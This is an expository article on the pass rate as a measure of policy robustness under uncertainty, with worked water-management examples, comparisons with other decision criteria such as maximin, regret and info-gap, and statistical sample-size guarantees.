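# Measuring policy robustness as the share of sampled scenarios in which all requirements hold

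## What the measure is and how it is calculated

A pass rate measures how reliably a plan works under uncertain future conditions. An analyst simulates the plan in many scenarios, each with different conditions, and calculates the fraction in which it meets every requirement. For example, if a reservoir operating rule both keeps a city supplied with water and prevents flooding in the valley below in 720 of 1,000 simulated scenarios, its pass rate is 72%.

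The measure goes by several names. Water planners call it satisficing robustness, because satisficing means judging an option by whether it is good enough, not by how good it is. Decision theorists call a closely related measure Starr's domain criterion, and researchers who train robots usually use the term success rate. The US Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), part of the study behind the next operating rules for the Colorado River's dams, defines robustness as the percent of futures in which a policy satisfies a performance goal. Foresters also use the measure, which the review *Adopting robust decision-making to forest management under climate change* lists as "global satisficing".

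### The parts and the formula

A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. For example, a release rule for a dam sets how much water to let through based on the current storage. A fixed design, such as a dike of a certain height, is the special case in which the action is the same whatever is observed.

A scenario, which planners also call a "state of the world" or "future", is one complete set of values for the uncertain conditions. In the Colorado River study, each scenario combines a streamflow trace (a year-by-year sequence of river flows) with a set of starting reservoir levels. Reclamation paired 400 traces with three sets of starting levels, giving 1,200 scenarios for each policy.

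A requirement is a performance measure with a threshold. Bureau of Reclamation analysts build each one from a time series, a threshold, a preferred direction and a frequency. For example, they require the monthly elevation of Lake Powell to stay above 3,500 feet in 100% of months. Requirements often come in sets. Reed and Herman (2016), in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, give three that a group of water utilities wanted to meet at the same time: reliability above 99%, drought restrictions in fewer than 20% of years, and a worst-case cost below 5%. Reliability depends on the number of years in which reservoir storage stays above 20%, so it already summarises one long run, and the pass rate then summarises across runs.

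The last input is the sampling distribution, the probability distribution from which the analyst draws the scenarios. Analysts sometimes state this distribution, but often they only imply it, for example by assembling a list of scenarios and counting each one once.

Let π stand for the policy, s₁ to s_N for the N scenarios, fⱼ for performance measure number j and cⱼ for its threshold. Then:

pass rate(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1[ fⱼ(π, sᵢ) meets cⱼ ]

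The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside the bracket holds and 0 otherwise. Within one scenario the formula multiplies these ones and zeros, so a single failed requirement makes the product 0. The sum counts the scenarios whose product is 1, and dividing by N gives their share of all sampled scenarios.

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, describe every robustness measure as three operations. The analyst transforms the raw performance values, chooses which scenarios to include, and condenses the results into one number. To calculate the pass rate, the analyst replaces each value with "satisfied" or "not satisfied", includes all scenarios, and takes the mean. A worst-case measure leaves the performance values unchanged and includes only the worst scenario.

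If the analyst draws the scenarios at random, the pass rate estimates the probability, under the sampling distribution, that all requirements hold. In the university lecture *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, Doss-Gollin (2026) writes this probability as D(a) = ∫ 1[g(a, s) ≥ τ] p(s) ds, where a is the policy, g the performance measure, τ the threshold and p(s) the sampling density of the scenarios. Safety engineers work with the complement, the probability of failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) count any violation of a system's specification as a failure, so the probability that the specification holds is one minus the probability of failure.

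The words "under the sampling distribution" matter because people mostly use this measure when they have no agreed distribution. McPhail and colleagues define deep uncertainty as when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how important the various outcomes are, or how outside conditions might change. Reclamation considers future flows on the Colorado deeply uncertain, so its analysts chose traces to cover a broad range with few gaps, not to match any forecast. They use the resulting percentages to rank policies, not as likelihoods of success. The arithmetic is the same as in the older risk analysis that Reclamation contrasts with its new method. That analysis reported the percent of traces that crossed a critical threshold. The two methods differ in the set of traces and in how people use the result.

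### Two reservoir policies

Suppose a reservoir must cope with droughts and floods. Drought severity x and flood severity y each lie between 0 and 1, and the analyst draws both uniformly and independently. Policy A keeps the reservoir moderately full. It meets the supply requirement if x ≤ 0.8 and the flood requirement if y ≤ 0.9. Policy B keeps the reservoir fuller, which helps in a drought but leaves less room for floodwater. It meets the supply requirement if x ≤ 0.95 and the flood requirement if y ≤ 0.7.

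Since the draws are independent, the chance that both requirements hold is the product of the separate chances, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for A and 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 for B. On a square with x along one side and y along the other, each product is the area of the rectangle in which the policy passes. Starr's criterion concerns the same quantity, the volume of the space of plausible futures in which performance is acceptable. McPhail and colleagues note that the fraction of sampled scenarios in which the policy passes is a simplified substitute for this volume.

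With two uncertain quantities and straight boundaries the analyst can calculate the area directly. With a reservoir simulator and decades of monthly flows nobody can, so the analyst samples. Ten draws might look like this:

| Scenario | Drought x | Flood y | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.45 | passes | passes |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.31 | fails on supply | passes |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.76 | passes | fails on flood |
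| 4 | 0.64 | 0.08 | passes | passes |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.52 | fails on supply | fails on supply |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.94 | fails on flood | fails on flood |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.63 | passes | passes |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.83 | passes | fails on flood |
| 9 | 0.49 | 0.22 | passes | passes |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.39 | passes | passes |

A passes in seven of the ten scenarios and B in six, so their estimated robustness is 70% and 60%. The true values are 72% and 66.5%. Another ten draws could give different counts, and a confidence interval indicates how far off such an estimate may be.

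A and B have different results in only 26.5% of the square. Both pass when x ≤ 0.8 and y ≤ 0.7, which covers 56% of it, and both fail in 17.5%. A alone passes in 16% (milder droughts, fairly severe floods), and B alone passes in 10.5% (severe droughts, milder floods). A scores higher only because, under uniform sampling, the region where it alone passes is larger.

### Why "all requirements" differs from an average

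In the ten draws, A meets the supply requirement eight times and the flood requirement nine times. These rates average 85%, well above A's pass rate of 70%, because the failures fall in different scenarios. Droughts cause the failures in scenarios 2 and 5, and a flood causes the one in scenario 6.

The share of scenarios in which all requirements hold (the joint rate) depends on how often each requirement fails and how much those failures overlap. If two requirements each hold in 90% of scenarios and fail in the same 10%, the joint rate is 90%. If they never fail together, the failures add up to 20% and the joint rate is 80%. If they fail independently, it is 81%. The joint rate cannot exceed the lowest of the separate rates, and it cannot fall below 100% minus the sum of the separate failure rates (or below zero). With ten requirements at 90% each, it could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, and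 would be about 35% if they failed independently.

Published results often report requirements one at a time, which leaves readers with this problem. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) gives, for seven policies, the percent of 400 futures in which Lake Powell always stays above 3,500 feet and the percent in which Lake Mead always stays above 975 feet, both for 2027 to 2039. Each level leaves a buffer above the elevation at which the dam can no longer produce hydropower. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

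| Policy | Lake Powell holds | Lake Mead holds | Possible range for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 4% | 32% | 0–4% |
| Basic Coordination | 19% | 62% | 0–19% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 81% | 74% | 55–74% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 94% | 77% | 71–77% |
| Supply Driven, shortages by priority | 35% | 69% | 4–35% |
| Supply Driven, shortages pro rata | 35% | 81% | 16–35% |
| Representative Preferred | 58% | 72% | 30–58% |

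Maximum Operational Flexibility beats Representative Preferred on the joint measure, because its lowest possible joint rate (71%) is above Representative Preferred's highest (58%). Whether it also beats Enhanced Coordination is uncertain, because their ranges touch. The true joint rates probably lie towards the upper ends of the ranges, since the same dry decades drain both lakes, though a rule that holds water back in Lake Powell also keeps it out of Lake Mead. Settling the comparison with Enhanced Coordination requires a count of the futures in which both requirements hold.

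### Reinforcement learning and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning produces policies by trial and error. At each step, a program receives the state of its environment, or a partial observation of it such as a robot's joint angles or a camera image, and the policy selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the program receives a numerical reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and its return is the total reward, often with later rewards discounted. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. Much of this training takes place in a simulator, where falls don't damage a real robot.

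Training aims to increase a policy's return, but researchers often report its success rate, which is a pass rate that treats each episode as a scenario. The robotics paper *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Each of N episodes starts from a random reset of the task, and the policy runs for a fixed number of steps with exploration noise off. Each success is recorded as 1 and each failure as 0, and the success rate is the average. N is typically 20 in simulation and 10 on a real robot. *AutoEval* (2025), a system that tests robot policies with little human help, estimates the same quantity, the probability of success over a distribution of initial states. After each real trial, it uses a second policy to return the scene to a suitable starting state, so that the trials stay faithful to that distribution.

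Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which someone trained or tested a policy and those in which people use it. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification (2026)* write the nominal distribution of states as p₀(s) and the actual one as p(s). For example, droughts on a river may grow longer, which moves p away from p₀. The observations can also change while the distribution of states stays the same, as when a gauge starts to misread the inflow. If an analyst can bound the size of the change, the notes suggest treating the actual distribution as unknown but within some distance of the nominal one. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning (2026)* gives a small example using Frozen Lake, a toy problem in which an agent crosses ice to a goal and its moves sometimes fail. The experimenters varied the slip probability assumed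 in planning separately from the one in execution. One robust planner that assumed a 30% slip probability reached the goal in 58% of runs when the actual probability was 10%. The success rate in that setting depends on both probabilities, so reporting it for the policy alone is incomplete.

### The four choices behind a pass rate

Anyone who reports a pass rate has chosen the requirements, the scenarios, the weights of the scenarios, and what happens during a run.

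A policy's robustness score depends on the threshold set for each requirement, and Doss-Gollin calls that threshold a value judgment. He compares three dikes under low, medium and high sea-level rise. The low dike yields net benefits of $9 million, $2 million and −$6 million in those scenarios, the medium dike $3 million, $4 million and $1 million, and the high dike −$2 million, $3 million and $8 million. If "good enough" means at least $1 million, the medium dike passes in all three scenarios and the others pass in two. At a threshold of $3 million, the medium and high dikes tie at two out of three, and at $4 million each dike passes in one.

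The analyst decides which conditions vary across the scenarios and over what range. For the Colorado River, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) treats future streamflow as the main driver of performance, so the study varies streamflow most thoroughly. For a robot arm, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) lists objects, their positions, lighting, backgrounds and table textures as conditions to vary. Any condition the analyst holds fixed has no influence on the score, however much it may matter in use.

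The formula above gives every sampled scenario the weight 1/N, so a region with many samples counts for more than a region with few. In another of Doss-Gollin's examples, a dike scores 0.70 when the scenarios are spread evenly over 0 to 2 metres of sea-level rise, and 0.90 when they cluster around 0.3 to 0.7 metres. The number of trials per task can also set the weights. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) pools robot trials across a benchmark's tasks, with the same number of trials for each, so every task counts equally even if users would request some tasks more often than others.

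A test may randomise only the starting state, or it may disturb the system throughout the run. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), the random input is a sequence of disturbances, one for each time step, so a scenario is everything the environment does to the system from start to finish. The rule for checking requirements over time matters just as much. *SOLE-R1* counts an episode as a success if the goal condition holds at any moment. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) is stricter with its simulated four-legged "ant" robot, which has to last the full 16 seconds, never let its body sink below 0.31 metres, average at least 0.5 metres per second, and stay upright and on course from the first second onward. The policy passes if at least 16 of 20 episodes do. A longer run can only raise a given policy's pass rate under an "at any moment" rule, because it adds chances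 to succeed, and can only lower it under an "at every moment" rule, because it adds chances to fail. For example, a Lake Powell scenario fails if the reservoir is below 3,500 feet for even one month in thirteen years.

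## Where the measure comes from in decision theory, and what it leaves out

The operations researcher Martin Starr introduced his domain criterion in 1962. Both his original rule and the pass rate measure the size of a region in which an option does well. But Starr measured a region of probabilities, not of futures, and counted an option as doing well only where it was the best one available.

### Starr's original rule

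Starr's rule is for a decision-maker who can list the possible states of the world but knows nothing about how likely each is. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe the rule in *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of how planners use the idea of robustness. The decision-maker considers every possible assignment of probabilities to the states, weights these assignments equally, and chooses the option that has the highest expected payoff under the largest share of them. Schneller and Sphicas analysed the rule in 1983 and compared it with the older rules of Wald, Hurwicz, Savage and Laplace, which appear below.

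Suppose a farmer must choose a crop before knowing whether the year will be wet or dry. Rice earns 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while millet earns 60 either way. If p is the probability of a dry year, rice has an expected income of 100(1 − p), which exceeds 60 when p is below 0.4. Rice is the better crop for 40% of the possible values of p and millet for the other 60%, so the farmer plants millet. With three states, the possible probability assignments fill a triangle instead of a line, and with four they fill a tetrahedron, so the farmer would compare areas or volumes.

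Laplace's much older rule uses a single probability assignment, in which every state is equally likely. Starr thought this made the choice too sensitive to that assignment. His own rule also uses a uniform distribution, but over the possible probability assignments instead of the states.

A weakness of Starr's rule is that adding an option similar to the leading one can make a different option win. Suppose the farmer can also plant sorghum, which earns 53 in a wet year and 63 in a dry one. Sorghum beats millet when p is above 0.7, so the shares become 40% for rice, 30% for millet and 30% for sorghum. Rice now wins, although nothing about rice or millet has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to plurality voting, in which similar candidates split the vote. Each probability assignment counts as one vote for the option that does best under it.

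Approval voting, in which each voter supports every acceptable candidate, avoids the problem if the standard of acceptability is fixed. If the farmer instead counts the values of p for which a crop's expected income is at least 50, millet scores 100% and rice 50%, with or without sorghum on the list. Mogensen and Thorstad take this as a strong reason to count the cases in which an option is good enough rather than those in which it is best. They also admit that other voting methods, which need no threshold, might do better than both.

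### How "best" became "good enough"

The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people with limited time and knowledge make decisions. In his account, a person sets a minimum level for each goal, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that meets every level. Users of the pass rate keep the minimum levels but drop the search, since they compare all the policies. For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that Simon's grounds for satisficing, such as the effort a longer search takes, can justify the rule planners use.

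Mogensen and Thorstad find a closer match in the philosopher Michael Slote, who argued in 1984 that a person may reasonably accept a good price for a house even when a higher one is available with no extra effort. Awkwardly, that view permits choosing an option that is worse than another in every state. The pass rate has the same problem, because two policies that pass in the same scenarios tie even if one of them performs better in all of them. They respond by treating robustness as a necessary condition for a good choice and breaking such ties on other grounds.

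According to *Satisficing Models under Uncertainty*, by Jaillet, Jena and colleagues, Abraham Charnes and William Cooper were the first to bring satisficing into mathematical optimisation, in 1963. Their P-model selects the decision most likely to meet all the constraints, given a known distribution. An analyst who draws scenarios from that distribution and picks the decision that meets all the constraints in the largest share of them is solving the P-model approximately.

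Hashimoto, Loucks and Stedinger (1982) proposed a related measure in *Robustness of Water Resources Systems*, the likelihood that a project's actual cost stays within a set ratio of the lowest possible cost for the conditions that occur. In 1990 Eiselt and Langley added target values to the domain criterion itself.

Planners learned Starr's name partly through Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, who developed Robust Decision Making, a method that tests strategies in a large set of simulated futures. Lempert has presented the method's standard of robustness as inspired by the domain criterion, but its users look for strategies that perform acceptably, not optimally, and they usually count futures instead of probability assignments. By 2018 McPhail and colleagues were using Starr's name for the pass rate, and Doss-Gollin now teaches the pass rate as the "domain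 criterion". In the three-crop example, the old and new meanings lead to different choices. Rice has the largest domain in Starr's sense, but with a threshold of 50 it passes in only one of the two states, while millet and sorghum pass in both.

### The pass rate beside its rivals

Suppose a city's river may lose up to 40% of its flow, and the city is choosing among four projects. The table gives each project's net benefit in millions of dollars.

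| Project | No decline | 10% decline | 20% decline | 30% decline | 40% decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 20 | 12 | 4 | 2 | −7 |
| Reservoir | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Desalination plant | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leak repair | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the city requires a net benefit of at least $5 million, the desalination plant has the highest pass rate, 80%, but other criteria lead to different choices.

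| Project | Pass rate | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average payoff | Passes up to a decline of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 40% | −7 | 13 | 6.2 | 10% |
| Reservoir | 60% | 1 | 11 | 5.4 | 20% |
| Desalination plant | 80% | 1 | 19 | 5.0 | fails with no decline |
| Leak repair | 0% | 4 | 16 | 4.0 | fails with no decline |

Under maximin, which goes back to Abraham Wald, the city compares worst payoffs and chooses leak repair. Under Leonard Savage's minimax regret, it calculates each project's regret in each scenario, which is the gap between the project's payoff and the best payoff available there. It chooses the reservoir, whose largest regret is the smallest. Under Laplace's rule, it compares plain averages and chooses the canal. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the best and worst payoffs, with the decision-maker choosing the weight. With equal weights, the canal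 scores 6.5 and again ranks first, but as the weight on the worst payoff grows, the choice shifts towards leak repair.

The last column uses the measure from info-gap theory, a method for decisions without probabilities that Yakov Ben-Haim developed. The analyst starts from a reference scenario, here no decline, and considers wider and wider sets of scenarios around it. In Ben-Haim, in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, the robustness of an option r is

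ĥ(r) = max { h : G(r, q) ≤ G_c for every q in Q(h) }

where q is the uncertain quantity, G the loss, G_c the largest acceptable loss and Q(h) the set of values within uncertainty horizon h. In words, it is the distance from the reference scenario within which the option never fails. The reservoir comes first, because it passes at every decline up to 20%. The desalination plant scores zero because it fails in the reference scenario, although it passes in all the others.

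The pass rate is a form of Laplace's rule, although the two look different in this table. If every payoff of at least 5 is replaced with 1 and every other payoff with 0, the desalination plant's row becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The average of that row is 0.8, which is the plant's pass rate. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noticed the same equivalence in 1972 for a measure of their own, the share of all acceptable long-run outcomes that remain reachable after a first decision. With unequal weights, maximising the pass rate is the same as maximising expected utility when success is worth 1 and failure 0. The measure therefore still uses probabilities, but it departs from standard decision theory in how it values outcomes.

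Mogensen and Thorstad reconstruct the planners' reason for counting scenarios as a worry about relying on one best guess, since a policy that is optimal under the best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't exclude. Counting also takes intermediate cases into account, which rules based only on the best and worst cases ignore. If two tax policies do equally well when markets work as in textbooks and equally badly when they fail severely, such a rule ranks them as equal, even if one does better when markets fail moderately.

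This argument rests on intuition, and Mogensen and Thorstad think it has to. Evidence that robust satisficing produces better long-term decisions would require observing the outcomes of those decisions over decades, which nobody has yet been able to do.

### When the ranking holds whatever the probabilities

Some policies can be compared without probabilities. Jaillet and colleagues define a policy's tolerance set as the scenarios in which it meets all its constraints. If one policy's tolerance set contains another's, the first policy scores at least as high under every weighting of the scenarios. In the table, the reservoir passes wherever the canal does and also at a 20% decline, so the canal cannot score higher under any weighting. The same holds for info-gap robustness, which is why Jaillet and colleagues place both measures in one family.

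Ben-Haim studies when the option with the greatest info-gap robustness also has the greatest probability of success. The two rankings can differ. His main theorem gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for them to match. One is monotonicity, meaning that the loss moves in one direction as the uncertain quantity grows. The other, which he calls coherence, links the growth of the sets Q(h) to the actual probability distribution.

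A simple case shows why this result is possible. Suppose every option's loss rises with a single uncertain quantity, and the choice of option affects neither that quantity's distribution nor the sets Q(h). Each option succeeds up to some cut-off and fails beyond it. A higher cut-off means a wider safe range and at least as high a probability of success, whatever the distribution. Ben-Haim applies the theory to a foraging animal that must not lose more than a critical amount of energy before it next feeds. Where the conditions hold, the animal improves its chance of survival by making its energy budget robust, without knowing the probabilities. Aiming for the smallest possible loss is more fragile, since any unfavourable error in the estimate means missing the target.

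With two uncertain quantities, the info-gap and pass-rate rankings can easily disagree. In the earlier reservoir example, with drought severity x and flood severity y, policy A passes if x ≤ 0.8 and y ≤ 0.9, and policy B passes if x ≤ 0.95 and y ≤ 0.7. Around the reference scenario (0.5, 0.5), x and y can each change by up to 0.3 before A fails but only by 0.2 before B fails. Around (0.7, 0.3), they can each change by only 0.1 before A fails but by 0.25 before B fails. Changing the reference scenario therefore reverses the info-gap ranking, while A has the higher pass rate under uniform sampling in both cases.

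Sniedovich (2022), a long-standing critic of info-gap theory, argues in *Review 3-2022* that its focus on the neighbourhood of a reference scenario is a basic flaw. Under deep uncertainty that scenario may be little better than a guess, and nothing guarantees that the true conditions lie near it. He also points out that the method is a kind of maximin applied within that neighbourhood, and that "distance" has no obvious meaning when scenarios differ in temperature, gas concentration and land area at once. McPhail and colleagues leave info-gap out of their comparison because it is local. The pass rate covers the whole sampled range and needs no reference scenario, but it requires weights on the scenarios.

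### Equal weights and deep uncertainty

Counting every scenario equally has the same effect as assuming a uniform distribution. If deep uncertainty means that no distribution is justified, it is unclear why this one would be.

The problem already affects Starr's rule, which uses a uniform distribution over probability assignments. Mogensen and Thorstad recall Savage's argument that a person who assigns probabilities to probabilities can average them to get a single probability for each state. In the farmer's case, averaging p evenly over 0 to 1 gives 0.5, the assignment that Starr did not want to depend on.

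A defender can reply that weights over probability assignments need not be probabilities. If the evidence supports only a vague range of assignments, no single one is true, and the weights merely measure how much of the range favours each option. Mogensen and Thorstad think this may work, though it fits poorly with the way planners describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a true value exists. But the reply doesn't help with a count of scenarios, because exactly one state of the world will turn out to be actual, so weights over states behave just like probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge of implicitly introducing probabilities harder to escape here, and the equivalence with Laplace's rule supports them.

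A more practical response is to report which weights would change the decision. The reservoir in the table scores higher than the desalination plant only if the probability of no decline exceeds the combined probability of the 30% and 40% declines. People who disagree about the exact probabilities may still agree about which of these is larger.

Robalino and Lempert did something similar for climate policy in 2000, in a study that Mogensen and Thorstad use as their main example. They compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two, using 1,611 plausible combinations of parameter values. They then mapped which policy performed best for different probabilities that climate change causes high damage and that the economy departs from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combination was preferable to the tax alone when both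 probabilities were moderate or large. Such a map gives a decision-maker more information than a single percentage that weights all scenarios equally.

### What the threshold decides

Changing the threshold can reorder the options, as in the earlier example of the three dikes. The choice of threshold also sets an attitude to risk, often without anyone discussing it.

A demanding threshold, which McPhail and colleagues associate with high risk aversion, lowers the scores but can favor a riskier project in the ranking. At a threshold of $4 million, leak repair passes in every scenario, so the city makes the same cautious choice as under maximin. At $10 million, only the canal ever passes, so a city that raises its threshold out of caution could end up choosing the only project that can lose money.

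Defenders can answer that many thresholds come from outside the analysis, such as the lake level below which a dam can no longer generate power. Where a threshold has no such outside basis, the analyst can at least report the pass rate at several values.

Users of Robust Decision Making often set the threshold in terms of regret, so that a policy passes if it comes close enough to the best available. This creates the same problem the farmer had with sorghum. Suppose a project passes when its regret is at most $3 million. Without the canal as an option, the reservoir passes in 80% of scenarios and leak repair in 60%. Adding the canal raises the best available payoff in the two wettest scenarios, so the reservoir's pass rate falls to 40% while leak repair stays at 60%. Leak repair now ranks above the reservoir, even if the city never builds the canal.

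Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to avoiding such reversals and recommend a fixed, absolute threshold, especially when the aim is to avoid catastrophe. If an unpreventable runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

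### How badly a policy fails

If the canal lost $700 million instead of $7 million at a 40% decline, its pass rate would still be 40%, but its average payoff would drop from $6.2 million to −$132.4 million. The pass rate depends only on whether a policy fails. Jaillet and colleagues show that, across the whole family, policies with the same tolerance set receive the same score, however far they fall short outside it.

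Ignoring the severity of a failure does little harm in some problems. Jaillet and colleagues consider failures whose consequences are hard to quantify, such as a project that overruns its deadline or a service that does not arrive. McPhail and colleagues recommend satisficing measures where a system faces a hard constraint, giving the example of a city that must not run out of water. Even there, the measure counts a one-day shortage the same as a three-month one.

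An analyst can add a second, more lenient threshold to mark disaster, such as a loss of more than $5 million. The canal crosses this threshold in one scenario out of five, and the other projects never do. The analyst has to report this rate separately. Including the threshold in the joint pass rate would change nothing, because every project that earns at least $5 million has already avoided a loss. The analyst can also score the size of the shortfall, using criteria of the type that Brown and Sim proposed in 2009 and Jaillet and colleagues describe. Under these criteria, a policy whose shortfall is no larger than another's in every scenario never scores lower, so differences among failures can affect the ranking.

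### Scoring the margin instead

Control engineers can measure how safely a requirement holds or how badly it fails. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities over time, such as "the lake always stays above 3,500 feet" or "the robot reaches the charging station within 20 seconds". *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) uses the language's "robustness degree", a number that is positive when the requirement holds and negative when it fails. This section calls it the margin.

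For a simple limit, the margin is the distance from the limit. If Lake Powell stands at 3,520 feet and the requirement is 3,500, the margin is 20 feet. For an "always" requirement, the analyst takes the smallest margin over the period, and for an "eventually" requirement, the largest. When several requirements must hold together, their combined margin is the smallest of the separate margins. One violated requirement therefore makes the result negative, just as a single zero makes the product zero in the pass rate. Taking the smallest margin also requires someone to choose a common scale, because 20 feet of water and two percentage points of supply reliability can't be compared directly.

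Averaging the margin over scenarios has its own drawback, because it can favor a project that often fails. In the city's example, the margin is the payoff minus 5, so ranking projects by average margin is the same as ranking them by average payoff. The canal fails in three out of five scenarios, but its large surpluses in wet conditions offset its failures in dry ones, so it ranks first with an average margin of 1.2. The desalination plant passes twice as often but has an average margin of zero.

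The margin has a clearer advantage as a training signal. Jones and colleagues trained a simulated robot to move around a grid in which each move went in a slightly random direction. They used Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of each action from experience, and updated the estimates after each episode. One version rewarded the robot only for satisfying the requirement, and the other rewarded it according to the margin.

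On an easy task, it made little difference whether the policy was trained on pass/fail results or on margins. The robot had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then stay out of blue regions for a short period. After 300 training episodes, both policies succeeded in all 500 test runs, with average margins of 0.23 for pass/fail training and 0.26 for margin training.

The harder task required the robot to enter both a green and a blue region every four time units, throughout an interval of 12 time units. After 1,200 episodes, the policy trained on the margin satisfied the requirement with probability 1, and the policy trained on pass/fail satisfied it with probability 0. Their average margins were 0.11 and −0.64, respectively. Training took about 258 seconds in both cases, so computing time does not explain the difference.

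Jones and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit. Under pass/fail training, a robot that almost alternates between the two regions on schedule receives the same zero as one that wanders aimlessly, so the algorithm searches at random until a policy happens to succeed. Under margin training, the near miss scores less negatively than aimless wandering, so the algorithm reinforces it and moves towards behaviour that works. The advantage should therefore be greatest where few policies ever succeed. If no policy can satisfy the requirement, pass/fail training cannot rank the policies, while margin training still finds one that comes close.

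The experiment covers two tasks in one small simulated world, and the result depends on limited training. With unlimited episodes, a policy trained to maximise the probability of success would succeed at least as often as one trained on the margin. Jones and colleagues also prove that, for "eventually" requirements, maximising the average margin maximises the probability of success, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the margin improves steadily as the system gets closer to its goal. The canal example shows what can happen when the average margin and the probability of success are not linked in this way. A developer can train on the margin to make learning easier and still judge the finished policy by its pass rate, as Jones and colleagues did when they compared their two robots.

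## How many scenarios are needed, and what the result guarantees

In the earlier reservoir example, policy A passed in seven of ten draws and policy B in six. From these draws alone, an analyst can't know the true pass rates, but can calculate how far off the estimates may be and how many more draws are needed to tell which policy has the higher rate. These calculations assume that the scenarios that arise where the policy is used come from the same distribution as the test scenarios. If they don't, the analyst also needs an upper bound on how much the two distributions differ.

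### Intervals and sample sizes

If an analyst draws N scenarios independently from one distribution, each passes with the same unknown probability p. The number of passes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The observed pass rate p̂ varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/N), which is at most 16 percentage points for 10 scenarios and 1.6 points for 1,000.

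A method for calculating 95% confidence intervals should produce a range that contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For pass rates, a common choice is the Wilson interval, whose endpoints are

[ p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z √( p̂(1−p̂)/N + z²/(4N²) ) ] / (1 + z²/N)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. *LLMs as MDP Designers* lists the interval for every possible result of ten trials. Seven successes give a range of 40% to 89% and six give 31% to 83%, so ten draws cannot settle whether A or B is better. Even ten successes out of ten leave a range of 72% to 100%. A reservoir rule that passes in 720 of 1,000 scenarios has a range of 69.1% to 74.7%.

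The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/N), is unreliable near 0% and 100%. After ten passes in ten runs, it has zero width. At low pass rates it can extend below zero, which is why *NeutronGym* (2026), a test of how well language models design neutron instruments, uses Wilson intervals. The Clopper–Pearson interval is more conservative. It uses exact binomial probabilities and contains the true rate with at least the stated probability, whatever N and p are. For 20 successes in 20 trials, its lower limit is 83.2%, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

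To choose a sample size in advance, an analyst can use Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the chance that p̂ misses p by ε or more to 2exp(−2Nε²), whatever the value of p. Setting this limit equal to δ gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, so the analyst needs 738 scenarios. A margin of 1 point takes 18,445. Halving the margin quadruples the number of scenarios. The formula is conservative, since the usual normal approximation gives about 385 scenarios for the 5-point margin even in the hardest case, p = 0.5. Neither number depends on how many uncertain quantities make up a scenario, so a river model with fifty unknowns needs no more scenarios than the reservoir example with two.

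These intervals apply only when the scenarios are drawn at random. The Bureau of Reclamation didn't draw its 400 Colorado River traces that way, so the percentage in which a policy passes is exact for those traces. A confidence interval around it would refer to a wider population of futures, from which the Bureau took no random sample.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose a policy passes every test. If its true failure probability were ε, the chance of N passes in a row would be (1−ε)^N. To rule out failure probabilities above ε with confidence 1−β, the analyst needs enough runs that

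(1−ε)^N ≤ β

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios takes 299 sampled scenarios with no failures, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. As a rule of thumb, if N sampled scenarios produce no failures, the failure probability is at most about 3/N at 95% confidence.

A guarantee is still possible if some runs fail, but it requires more runs. If k of the N runs fail, the left side becomes the probability of k or fewer failures, Σᵢ C(N,i) εⁱ(1−ε)^(N−i) for i from 0 to k, where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number of runs needed to certify a failure probability of at most 5% with 90% confidence.

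| Failures observed | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |

The analyst has to choose the number of runs before seeing the results. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 9.9% chance of getting through 45 runs without a failure. If a tester who sees one failure in those 45 runs extends the test to 77 runs and accepts the policy if no more occur, the policy's chance of acceptance rises to about 14.5%, so the promised 90% confidence no longer holds. Extending the test after each new failure weakens the guarantee further.

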